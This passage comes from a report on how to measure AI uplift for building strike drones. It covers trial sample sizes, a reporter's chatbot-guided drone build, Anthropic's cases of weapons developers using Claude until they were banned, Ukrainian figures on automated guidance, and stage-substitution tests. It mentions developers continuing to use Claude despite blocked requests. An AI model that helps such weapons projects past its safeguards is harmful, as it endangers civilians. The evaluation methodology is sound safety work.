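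Aguirre and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Bottlenecks are hard to identify before a trial starts. When planning their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would help most with assembling DNA, raising success from 58.5 to 85.5 percent, and least with growing cells, from 53 to 58 percent. In the trial, the AI group did 3 percentage points worse at assembling DNA and 14 points better at growing cells. A drone assessor should probably run a small pilot without AI to see where people get stuck, and then choose the stages to measure.

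The bottleneck can also disappear soon after the trial. RAND later gave the same cyber challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models carry out tasks on a computer, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with simple instructions and very little human oversight. Like the second robot-dog experiment, this measures capability. But it makes the original finding of little uplift a poor guide to what a novice could do with the newer tools, even though the finding was only a month old when RAND published the new results.

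### How many participants six stages need

Suppose that half of the people without AI can get a certain drone stage working, and an assessor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI raises that to 70 percent. With the usual threshold, a trial of a useless tool would produce a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

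p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the study needs about 90 people per group, or 180 in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the number to about 150 per group.

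Testing six stages and the whole task gives seven chances of a false alarm. Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2021), in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, give the chance of at least one as 1 − (1 − α)^M, where α is the significance threshold and M is the number of independent tests. For seven tests at a 5 percent threshold, that is about 30 percent, though the real figure would be lower because people who succeed at one stage tend to succeed at others. The simplest correction divides the threshold by seven, which changes 1.96 in the formula to 2.69 and raises the required sample to about 145 people per group.

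That trial would still have a one in five chance of missing the effect at any particular stage. If the results for the stages are independent, it has about a three in four chance of missing at least one of six real effects. An assessor who wants to claim only that AI helps at every stage can instead require every stage to pass the ordinary 5 percent threshold, without correction. *What usage and what hierarchical order for secondary endpoints?* (2024) describes this rule for medical trials. A trial would need about 160 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of passing at all six stages.

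The number for the whole task depends mainly on how many stages AI improves. Suppose the stages are independent, each has a 50 percent success rate without AI, and AI raises that rate to 70 percent for some of them.

| What AI improves | Change in whole-task success | People per group, whole task tested alone | People per group, one of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six stages | 1.6% to 12% | About 90 | About 145 |
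| Three stages | 1.6% to 4.3% | About 600 | About 950 |
| One stage | 1.6% to 2.2% | About 7,400 | About 11,700 |

The whole task is therefore not always harder to measure than a single stage. If AI helps at every stage, the gains multiply and about 90 people per group are enough, although the formula is only rough when so few people succeed. If AI helps at only one stage, a trial large enough to measure that gain will almost certainly miss the effect on the whole task. The assessor should then expect to find no detectable effect on the whole task, and this would not contradict a clear gain at the one stage.

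Most trials are much too small to assess several stages separately. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 55 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 75 percent on one stage, with no correction for other tests. If participants work in teams, as they did with the robot dog, the sample size is the number of teams. Ninety teams of four in each of two groups would require 720 people.

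Each participant in a six-stage trial also needs enough time to attempt every stage. The laboratory trial used about 22,600 hours of participants' time, but its main outcome still depended on nine people. Assessors could learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each one gets, as Hong and colleagues did, or by starting everyone at the two or three stages where participants in the pilot study got stuck. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that reports state what effects a small trial had the statistical power to detect. A report on a drone trial with 110 people might state that the trial could detect a large gain at one stage but would probably miss a gain in finished drones unless AI improved performance at most of the stages.

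## Evidence from real projects and from war

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the evidence about complete projects comes from people who tried for their own reasons. A reporter wanted to find out whether chatbots could teach him to build an attack drone. Weapons developers in several countries used Claude until Anthropic banned them. Ukraine's armed forces fly strike drones every day and have added automated guidance to many of them. None of these cases has a control group, but most involve the real hardware that simulator tests leave out.

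### One beginner and four chatbots

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter, planned a documentary to show that almost anybody could now build a lethal autonomous drone. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the months he spent working from four chatbots' instructions. His drone used chalk in place of a weapon.

Smith got a small computer to recognise and track a type of moving object in one day, but the aircraft took months. He lost one month waiting for a kit that never arrived. Wiring diagrams were missing or wrong, and he ended up hiring a helper, taking advice from drone experts in Africa and South Asia, and paying another expert to interpret what one of them had told him.

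In late July 2026, after several crashes, the drone flew under radio control and landed softly. Smith then had it fly a preset route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, followed the route using satellite positioning, returned to within a few feet of its launch point and hit the ground hard enough to break. According to Smith, the drone handled latitude and longitude correctly but not altitude. An assessor who scored the flight by horizontal distance from the destination would rate it excellent.

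The recognition software played no part in that flight, and Smith describes no other flight in which it steered the drone. The project therefore never tested terminal guidance, or tracking from a moving aircraft. One indication of how much work remained is that, according to CSIS, a Ukrainian company that sells target-recognition kits takes several weeks to a month to fit its finished product to a new type of drone. Smith's one day covered roughly the part that the company has finished before the fitting begins.

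A single attempt can prove that something is possible. Smith had to learn to solder for this project, yet he got recognition software running in a day, so an assessor shouldn't assume that beginners can't. But he doesn't report how often the software missed or lost its object, and one attempt can't provide a success rate for the whole project. Even a single failure would rule out only success rates above 95 percent by the usual statistical standard, because if 95 percent of beginners would succeed, one attempt would still fail 5 percent of the time.

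The attempt doesn't measure uplift either. Smith never tried without the chatbots, and the experts he hired did some of the work that might otherwise be credited to a chatbot. He might have finished the aircraft sooner by going to the experts first, in which case the chatbots' uplift on that stage was negative. Free recognition programs already exist, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on them, so the right comparison for that stage is a beginner who downloads one and reads the manual. The months Smith spent on the aircraft are also a poor measure of difficulty because they include the wait for the kit.

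Smith concludes that chatbots are good at code and bad at the physical world. His account of failure is easier to believe than an account of success would have been, because his film depended on success. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, Claude helped its team most with connecting to the robot, which seems to contradict Smith's conclusion, but that robot came from the factory already correctly wired.

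### Developers who already had the hardware

The people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had hardware and knew how to use it, a position Smith spent months trying to reach. They wanted software. Four of the six cases involved developing weapons, and Anthropic found that those four projects had progressed to very different degrees.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket. A test firing of the rocket appears to have failed, because within hours the developers were asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. In Russia, a small team, probably freelancers, began work on a drone swarm in mid-May 2026. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto development boards, which are computers for testing software before it goes into a finished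 machine, but Anthropic doesn't report any flights.

The other two projects, both in China, were further from producing hardware. One developer wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and some of the system's software. The other wrote 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences.

Software may not have been the bottleneck for all of these people, even though they all asked for it. The rocket test could have failed because of the guidance software, the rocket itself or the way the two fitted together. Anthropic doesn't give the cause, and the developers evidently didn't know it at first. One failed test is also normal in engineering. It counts against flight success on that day, but the group could still have reached build success later.

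An AI company also sees only the part of a project that people bring to it. Suppose 100 groups want to build a guided weapon. Eighty can't get materials or a workshop, so they never start writing flight software. The other 20 have the hardware and ask an AI model for help with the code. The company sees only those 20, so software appears to be the main obstacle even though it held up only one group in five.

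Anthropic learns of results in the same way. It knows about the failed rocket test because the developers came back for help, and it might have seen less evidence of a success. It says that its view of the Yemeni programme was limited. It also sees only part of the AI assistance, since the developer of the air-defence software ran another model on an internal network as well. Anthropic published a count of the military systems mentioned most often in that developer's conversations, but warned that the count reflects the developer's interests and not what the software could do.

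Anthropic's records also don't show how far the projects would have got, because the company bans people when it finds them. The swarm team had at most about three and a half months between starting work and the end of the period that Anthropic's report covers. The team had reached simulation and development boards by the time of the ban, and any readiness level for the project reflects only its progress up to then. The team might have been a week from a flight or unable to get any further. A ban doesn't necessarily stop a project either, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

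These six cases can't show how far most such projects get. Anthropic chose them as the "most notable and novel" it had found, so they probably got further than the average project it catches. But it might have missed a more careful group, and it wouldn't see one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

The cases do show that experienced developers thought a general-purpose model was worth using for this work, and kept using it even though its safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests. This is evidence about the value of software help to people who already have everything else they need, but how much time it saved them is unknown.

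### What automated guidance did for Ukrainian drones

War provides large numbers of flights, which neither Smith nor Anthropic could. CSIS's paper on autonomous warfare in Ukraine puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated those figures on the day the paper was released in March 2025. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the paper, got the figures from interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but the paper cites no count of flights.

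CSIS calls the result a three- to fourfold increase, which is right only if the starting rate is 20 percent. From 10 percent, the increase is seven- or eightfold. It is also unclear how many stages the comparison covers, because most of the discussion is about terminal guidance, but the paper's term "autonomous navigation" also includes navigating without satellite signals.

The starting rate is less certain than the rate with automated guidance. Elsewhere in the same paper, frontline operators say that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that in summer 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the 30 to 50 percent range for manually flown drones in general. If automated guidance brings everyone to 70 to 80 percent, ordinary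 pilots gain 55 to 70 points and the best pilots gain 20 to 50. The software would then help a force of beginners much more than a force of skilled pilots. CSIS also reports that soldiers learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives actual counts, though for only one team. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV unit in 2024 and 2025 and recorded what happened to its drones. The team's success rate varies depending on which attempts are included and what counts as success.

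| What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Flights that hit the target, whether or not the charge detonated | About 53% |
| Flights that hit the target and detonated | 43% |
| Drones supplied to the team that hit and detonated | About a third |
| Missions requested by commanders that ended in a hit | 20–30% |
| Missions that succeeded at something only an FPV drone could do | Under 10% |

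A quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, and the third figure is an estimate that assumes the team could repair none of them. The last figure is low because most of the team's flights were against targets that another weapon had already struck. CSIS doesn't say which of these rates its own figures correspond to, and it counts a strike as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius".

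Jajcay's counts also allow a rough check on the 70 to 80 percent figure. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's flights. Interference from other drones and from Ukraine's own jammers brought down at least another 6 percent, and in about 10 percent the drone reached its target but didn't detonate. If these categories don't overlap, about 10 percent of flights failed for other reasons, such as pilots' mistakes and dead batteries.

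If automated guidance had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming, and those drones had then done as well as the others, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 percent to 62 percent (43 out of 69). To get above 70 percent, the software would also have had to prevent many of the other failures. Nearly one in five drones that hit their targets failed to detonate, so even a drone that always reached its target would have succeeded only 81 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent would therefore have required either almost perfect guidance or counting duds as successes.

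Evidence from 2026 suggests that automated final guidance helps, but doesn't show how much. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that this guidance spread widely among FPV drones from 2025 and among longer-range drones in 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay had described, but he gives no success rate. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot says that his unit could not have hit one target 20 kilometres away without AI assistance. That is a single success, and the article doesn't show how many similar attempts failed. No public figures from 2026 seem to repeat the comparison with and without automated guidance.

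The national totals don't provide a hit rate. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's use of drones that year at more than 200,000 a month, or at least 2.4 million. Dividing hits by drones used gives about 34 percent, but a reusable drone can drop many munitions and score many hits. Units also earn points for every confirmed hit, which gives them a good reason to record hits but not misses.

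### Other explanations for the rise

Even if the 70 to 80 percent is accurate, several things besides the guidance software could account for part of the difference:

- In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million drones that year. If commanders gave the scarce ones to their best crews, the crews explain some of the success.
- The add-on modules bring new hardware as well as software, so the upgraded drone may also give its pilot a better picture.
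- CSIS finds that automated guidance works best against large targets such as tanks. A unit that saves its automated drones for tanks will record a higher success rate than one that uses ordinary drones against people in trenches.
- Some of the people who vouched for the figures work for companies in the drone business.
- Units adopted other kinds of drone that jamming can't affect during the same period, so an improvement across the whole fleet wouldn't all be due to AI.
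- The opponent changes too. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine shot down 80.2 percent of incoming Russian weapons in December 2025 and 90 percent in March 2026. The share that got through fell by half in three months, and nothing about the attackers' software need have changed.

A trial that assigned the modules to crews at random would deal with most of these. Armies are unlikely to run one during a war, although an army with too few modules for every crew could allocate them by lottery at no extra cost.

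### What people still supplied

In the Ukrainian comparison, software took over one part of a mission while people did nearly everything else. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same division in most frontline AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes it in a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, in mid-2025.

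Planning can take a lot of human work. The operator of a Ukrainian long-range drone told CSIS that he usually receives a 15- to 20-page mission plan that sets out the flight minute by minute. He doesn't know the analysts who write it. A group without such analysts wouldn't get the same results from the same drone.

The size of the gain therefore depends on how often the other stages succeed. At the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, guidance raises success from 15 to 75 percent. If those figures count only flights in which a pilot has already reached the area and marked a target, then for a group that gets only one flight in ten to that point, the same software raises overall success from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. That is still a fivefold increase, but the gain is 6 percentage points instead of 60.

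These figures estimate how much a finished guidance system, with software written by specialist companies, helps an army. They also don't measure uplift from a model like Claude, meaning how much the model would improve a group's chance of obtaining such a system. That improvement may be close to zero for a Ukrainian brigade that can order a ready-made module, but it could be large for a group that nobody will sell to.

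At least one reported attack went beyond this division of labour. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) reports that on July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The article is an opinion piece about a single attack, so it can't show how reliably such drones find their intended targets. The attack would count as a hit when scoring guidance, but as a failure when scoring detection if the drone was supposed to find a military target.

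### Which stage holds a builder back

Smith found the software easy and the hardware hard, while the developers in Anthropic's cases had hardware and wanted software. These findings can both be right, because people look for help with whatever they lack. Jajcay's team had a supply of drones and pilots, and lost more flights to jamming than to any other single cause.

The mission matters as well as the builder. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross Russian air defences, and analysts say fewer than 10 percent of its missiles and drones get through, according to *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP*, a summary of Associated Press reporting by the Ukrainian news site Ракурс. At that rate, even with perfect terminal guidance, more than 90 percent of the weapons would have no effect because they would never reach their targets.

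A large military may be limited by factors other than the drone itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers what the United States would face in a war with China. It would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and those alternatives don't yet exist. It would also need new doctrine, training and supply arrangements to use the drones to full effect. Not all of this could be done quickly, even with money and urgency.

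| Builder or user | Already had | What seems to have held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Money, time, chatbots, hired experts | Assembling the aircraft, altitude, joining the parts |
| Group in Yemen | Rocket hardware and expertise | Unknown; a test of the whole rocket failed |
| Swarm team in Russia | Software skills and development boards | Unknown; Anthropic's ban ended the record |
| Jajcay's team, 2024–25 | Drones, munitions, pilots | Jamming, then faulty drones |
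| Ukraine's long-range units, 2026 | Drones, analysts, planners | Air defences |
| Large military preparing for a major war | Money and trained staff | Production, doctrine, training |

The accounts agree most on integration. Smith never joined the two halves of his project. CSIS found that Ukraine had not combined its separate AI functions into one autonomous process, even though it was using hundreds of thousands of drones and companies were competing to supply them. Kostiuk and colleagues name software integration as a main driver of combat effectiveness, ahead of any one machine's performance.

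The sources agree less than they seem to, because they use "integration" in different senses. Smith meant getting a recognition program, an autopilot and a dozen wires to work in one aircraft. Kostiuk and colleagues mean software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons across an army. *Defining Autonomy*, the 2026 paper from CSIS, also uses that wider sense and argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system. A small group that wants one working drone needs the first kind and can mostly ignore the second, while an army needs both. A model that helps with one kind may not help with the other.

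Removing one bottleneck also leaves another as the main limit. If automated guidance had eliminated enemy jamming as a cause of failure for Jajcay's team, the largest loss left in his figures would have been the quarter of drones that couldn't take off. He blames cheap components and a lack of quality control at the many small workshops that assemble the drones. Better flight software wouldn't fix those problems, so the next improvement would have to come from the workshops. On a smaller scale, a model that wrote flawless terminal guidance would have done very little for Smith in July 2026, because his drone couldn't yet land.

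## Tests that measure the handovers between stages

Several of the real projects ran into trouble when people tried to join parts that worked separately, but a table of stage scores doesn't show how well the parts work together. An assessor can measure this on a harmless task. Suppose a team uses AI help to write three programs for a small indoor drone, which has to find a cart with a printed marker in a sports hall and keep it in view for one minute. The finder spots the marker and draws a box around the cart, the tracker keeps the box on the cart, and the follower steers the drone. This example and its results are invented.

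### Correct inputs and real inputs

In the ideal-input tests, the finder gets ordinary camera pictures because it comes first. The tracker starts from a hand-drawn box, and the follower gets the cart's true position from a simulator. If the three programs pass 96, 92 and 90 percent of their tests, multiplying these rates gives 79 percent, which looks like a good system.

A chained test runs the three stages together, passing the real output of each to the next. The finder finds the cart on 95 flights in 100, but the drone keeps it in view for the full minute on only 10. Both tests need the same hall, lighting, cart routes and pass marks, or some of the gap may come from one test being harder.

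Gaps this large do occur in robotics. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, tested a simulated robot arm on 64 pairs of kitchen tasks, ten times each. The arm completed the second task 98.0 percent of the time from a clean start, but only 14.2 percent of the time when it and the objects started where the first task had left them.

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that selected household skills worked on 77 to 100 percent of attempts from clean starting points. When the simulated robot chained its skills, it completed an average of 19.5 percent of the steps in its plan. The length of the plans explains some of this gap. If each step in a 12-step plan worked 90 percent of the time and the robot stopped at the first failure, it would complete about 54 percent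 of the steps on average. The rest is hard to attribute precisely because the researchers judged the separate skills and the chained runs by different criteria.

Handovers can also have little effect on success rates. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a robot used three skills in a row to pick up and lift an object. Each skill's success rate in the chain was within 3 percentage points of its rate when tested separately, and the whole chain succeeded 86 percent of the time. An assessor therefore can't assume that joining stages lowers success by a standard amount.

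Two versions of a stage can score the same when tested alone but perform differently in the chain. *VER* (2022) compared household-robot skills that could move the robot around with versions that could not. Both versions picked up objects 90 percent of the time in isolated tests, but the mobile skills did better on whole tasks because they could correct for a bad starting position.

A chained test measures the total loss but often can't show where it occurred. On 85 flights in the sports hall, the drone found the cart and then lost it. The log may not show whether the tracker lost the cart or the follower turned the camera away from it.

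Later stages may also get hardly any testing. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a robot task at a fridge that took about 15 steps. More than half of the attempts failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth, so the results provide very little evidence about the remaining 11 or so.

### Replacing one stage of a working system

Stage substitution deals with both problems. Testers begin with a reference system that already completes the mission, such as the five programs that Andon Labs joined for Drone-Bench. They replace one reference program with the team's version and fly the same missions again. Then they restore the reference program and replace a different one. This lets them judge the team's follower fairly even if its finder is very poor, and every result is in the same unit, missions completed.

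Suppose the reference system for the sports hall succeeds on 80 percent of flights. With the team's finder it succeeds on 76 percent, with the team's tracker on 72 percent, and with the team's follower on 30 percent. If the three losses are independent, the expected success rate with all three new programs is:

80% × (76 ÷ 80) × (72 ÷ 80) × (30 ÷ 80) ≈ 26%

The chained test gave 10 percent, so the handovers between the team's programs have cost about three fifths of the expected success.

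Even if the losses are not independent, that can't explain the whole shortfall. The three swaps lose 4, 8 and 50 flights in 100. Assuming no swap completes a flight that the reference system fails, the complete system should succeed on 18 flights in 100 if the swaps all lose different flights, and on 30 if their losses overlap as much as possible. It succeeded on only 10, so at least 8 flights in 100 failed with all three new programs together that the drone would have completed with any one of them alone.

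That conclusion treats the percentages as exact. With 100 flights for each version of the system, the share of expected success lost could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths. The test would show that the programs fit together badly, but it couldn't measure the loss precisely. Flying every version on the same cart routes should narrow the range.

The three-fifths figure also leaves out part of the loss in performance. The follower succeeded 90 percent of the time with true positions but only 30 percent of the time with the reference tracker's positions, evidently because it copes badly with small errors that the reference follower tolerates. The 30 percent already includes that loss, so the calculation counts only the failures that arose when the new programs had to work with one another.

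An assessor can't get the expected score for combined stages by multiplying scores from different tasks. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot benchmark, has separate tasks for reasoning, for physical execution and for the two combined. It reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 52.7 percent of the reasoning tasks, 39.0 percent of the execution tasks and 12.0 percent of the combined ones. The first two figures multiply to 20.6 percent, but the 8.6-point gap doesn't measure the loss at the handover, because the combined tasks are longer and different, and most failed attempts went wrong before the robot had to combine anything. Huang and colleagues attribute only 6 to 11 percent of the failures of three systems they examined to the combination itself. They plan to replace each half with a perfect stand-in, which would directly measure how much performance the systems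 lose when combining the two.

### Finding the faulty handover

To find the faulty handover, testers replace the programs two at a time and calculate each pair's expected success in the same way.

| Team's programs in the system | Expected success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Finder | – | 76% |
| Tracker | – | 72% |
| Follower | – | 30% |
| Finder and tracker | 68% | 67% |
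| Finder and follower | 29% | 28% |
| Tracker and follower | 27% | 11% |
| All three | 26% | 10% |

The tracker and follower are the only pair that falls well short. Adding the finder should reduce their 11 percent to about 10 percent, which is what the complete system achieved, so the handover between tracker and follower accounts for nearly all of the extra loss.

The next step is to find out why a handover fails by correcting one thing at a time. Zhang, Xiang and Chen saved each of their 640 handovers and replayed it with different corrections. Returning the arm to its starting position raised success from 14.2 to 82.8 percent. Hiding the moved objects from the camera then added only 1.7 points, which could be chance, while putting the objects back brought success to 92.8 percent. In one pair of tasks, the arm opened a drawer and then had to push a plate. It hit the drawer all ten times,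 even with the drawer erased from its camera picture, but succeeded every time when the drawer was closed.

The open drawer barely affected three of the nine possible next tasks but reduced five others to 4 successes in 10 or fewer. A handover score therefore applies to a pair of stages. An assessor who knows only that the arm opens the drawer reliably can't tell whether it can do the next task.

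Sometimes a stage's pass mark is too lenient for the next stage. Rui and colleagues' robot could count as having reached an object when it was only in the right area. When they required the object to be within arm's reach before the robot tried to pick it up, the robot completed a radio task it had previously failed. The check also found 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for the next step. The tracker test could have the same weakness if it passes boxes that are too inaccurate for the follower.

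### Published substitutions

Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, ran substitutions in both directions on software that had won a simulated driving contest. A version that got perfect information about its surroundings from the simulator scored 27.25 out of 100. Adding the real tracker reduced the score to 11.84. Limiting the view of the version with perfect information to 32 metres, the range of the system's main object detector, reduced its score to 7.76. The complete real system scored 1.99.

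In the other direction, they gave the real system perfect information about traffic signs, and its score tripled to 6.17. The real sign reader seemed to do little harm in the perfect system, where the score was still 24.69. That result is doubtful because the published figures for the sign reader match those for the positioning software in every column, so one set may be a copying error. Testing in both directions still makes sense, because a weak stage that does little damage in an otherwise excellent system may do a great deal in one that already performs poorly.

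The driving study also shows that a poor outcome measure can reward worse performance. Removing a step that cleaned up the detector's output raised the real system's score from 1.99 to 2.45, although the share of the route the car completed fell from 39 to 9 percent. The car got stuck early, so it had less time to break traffic rules, which the score penalises. Measuring only mission success would have avoided this problem.

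When no program performs a stage perfectly, people can simulate one that does by correcting the stage's output. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a system that captioned photographs. One component listed what was in the picture, a second composed possible captions, and a third chose the best. Its captions were satisfactory for 57.8 percent of 1,000 images. Correcting only the first component's output raised this to 68.0 percent, only the second's to 59.3 percent, and only the third's to 73.6 percent. Correcting all three gave 86.9 percent, close to the 89 percent predicted by multiplying the separate improvements. The designers had expected the first component to matter most, but correcting the third helped most.

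Correcting one stage can also make the final result worse. When people corrected only the list of activities in each picture, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 percent, because the next component sometimes couldn't form a sensible sentence from the corrected words. Similarly, in an uplift study, AI could improve a team's tracker but leave the whole drone no better, or even slightly worse.

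*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided a language-model agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and tested all 16 combinations of using either a weak default model or a stronger one for each stage. On algebra problems, the agent scored 21.6 percent with the default model throughout. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning alone lowered the score to 18.4 percent, but using it for both planning and action raised the score to 63.2 percent. Action probably supplied most of the gain, but an assessor who tested the stronger model only in planning would have concluded that it did not help.

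### Six stages, with and without AI

Each stage can be either the reference version or the team's, so three stages have eight combinations, all shown in the table above, and six stages have 2⁶, or 64. At 100 flights per combination, testing one team's six-stage system takes 6,400 flights.

A smaller design needs 13 combinations and 1,300 flights: the reference system, six single replacements, five pairs of neighbouring stages and the complete new system. Testers can leave out the pairs at first. If the complete system does about as well as they would predict from the single replacements, they may not need the pairs, though a good handover could in principle offset a bad one. Running this many flights is realistic in a simulator, as Anthropic's guidance test showed, but not with real aircraft.

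The smaller design can miss problems between stages that aren't neighbours. If the finder and the follower share a small computer, for example, one may slow the other down even though no data passes directly between them. Testing all 15 pairs would catch this and bring the total to 23 combinations. Faults that appear only when three new programs run together would show up in the complete system, but the testers would still have to locate the cause.

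The strike-drone list doesn't fit this design exactly, because payload integration has no public score and electronic-warfare resilience is a condition under which to test the other stages. That leaves five replaceable parts, including the airframe, which give 32 combinations.

To measure uplift, an assessor runs the same tests on systems from teams with AI and teams without it. Suppose the programs from the teams without AI score 64, 56 and 24 percent in the reference system. Based on these scores, their complete drone should succeed in 13 percent of missions, but it succeeds in 9 percent. The drone with AI-assisted programs should succeed in 26 percent but succeeds in 10 percent. AI has doubled the expected success rate but raised the actual rate by only one percentage point, because the AI-assisted programs fit together worse. The opposite result is just as possible if AI helps mainly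 with connecting the parts, as Claude did with the robot dog.

Substitution also helps with teams that don't finish. If a team never gets its tracker working, testers can still score its finder and follower in the reference system, while recording the team's complete drone as a failure. This way, the comparison isn't limited to teams that got far enough. The sample size is still the number of teams, not the number of flights.

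### What a reference system can distort

A reference system suits some designs better than others. For example, the reference follower may need a new position ten times a second, while a good tracker supplies better positions five times a second. The tracker would score badly in this test but might do well with a follower designed for it. Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters by changing their default model and ranking the tested models again. The order stayed the same for 92 percent of pairs of models on reasoning but only 58 percent on reflection, where chance would give 50 percent. Using two quite different reference systems would show an assessor which results depend on the choice.

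A drone trained end to end has no separate tracker to replace, so testers can compare only complete missions.

Replacement parts have to fit, so testers must tell every team what data each program will receive, in what units and how often. Agreeing on those details is a large part of integration, which means the testers do some of the work the test is supposed to measure. A group that starts from nothing could lose much more performance at its handovers than these teams do. To measure that loss, the assessor can let some teams choose their own formats and test only their complete systems.

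Publishing the reference system can be dangerous. Andon Labs' programs can find and follow a person, and a reference system for a strike drone would give readers most of the software for one. Even without the weapon, a builder could use each program in place of one they couldn't write. An assessor can publish the complete method and code for a task like following a cart, and keep any more sensitive reference system private. Outsiders would then have to trust the results from the private system, unless a second qualified group repeated the tests under the same restrictions.

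### What to report

Huang and colleagues publish a profile card for each robot system they diagnosed. The card records how often the system succeeded and where its failed attempts first went wrong. A drone assessment could use a similar format, with separate entries for stages and handovers.

| Entry | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage | Ideal-input score, success in the reference system, number of tests, and how many teams got the stage working | Follower: 90% with true positions; 30% in a reference system that scores 80%; 100 flights each; one team, which succeeded |
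| Each handover | What passes between the stages, expected and observed success of the pair, and the cause of any shortfall | Tracker to follower: cart's position; 27% expected, 11% observed; cause unknown |
| Whole mission | Missions attempted and completed, expected success, range for the share lost, and where failed flights first went wrong | 10 of 100 completed; 26% expected; roughly 20% to 80% of that lost; 5 failures in finding, 85 in tracking or following |
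| Uplift | Whole-mission, stage and handover results with and without AI, and the number of teams | 10% with AI, 9% without; 26% and 13% expected; one team in each group, so no general conclusion |

The whole-mission entry should also list the decisions people made and the flight conditions. If the assessor couldn't test a stage, they should mark its row "not tested" and apply the expected success only to missions that don't need that stage.
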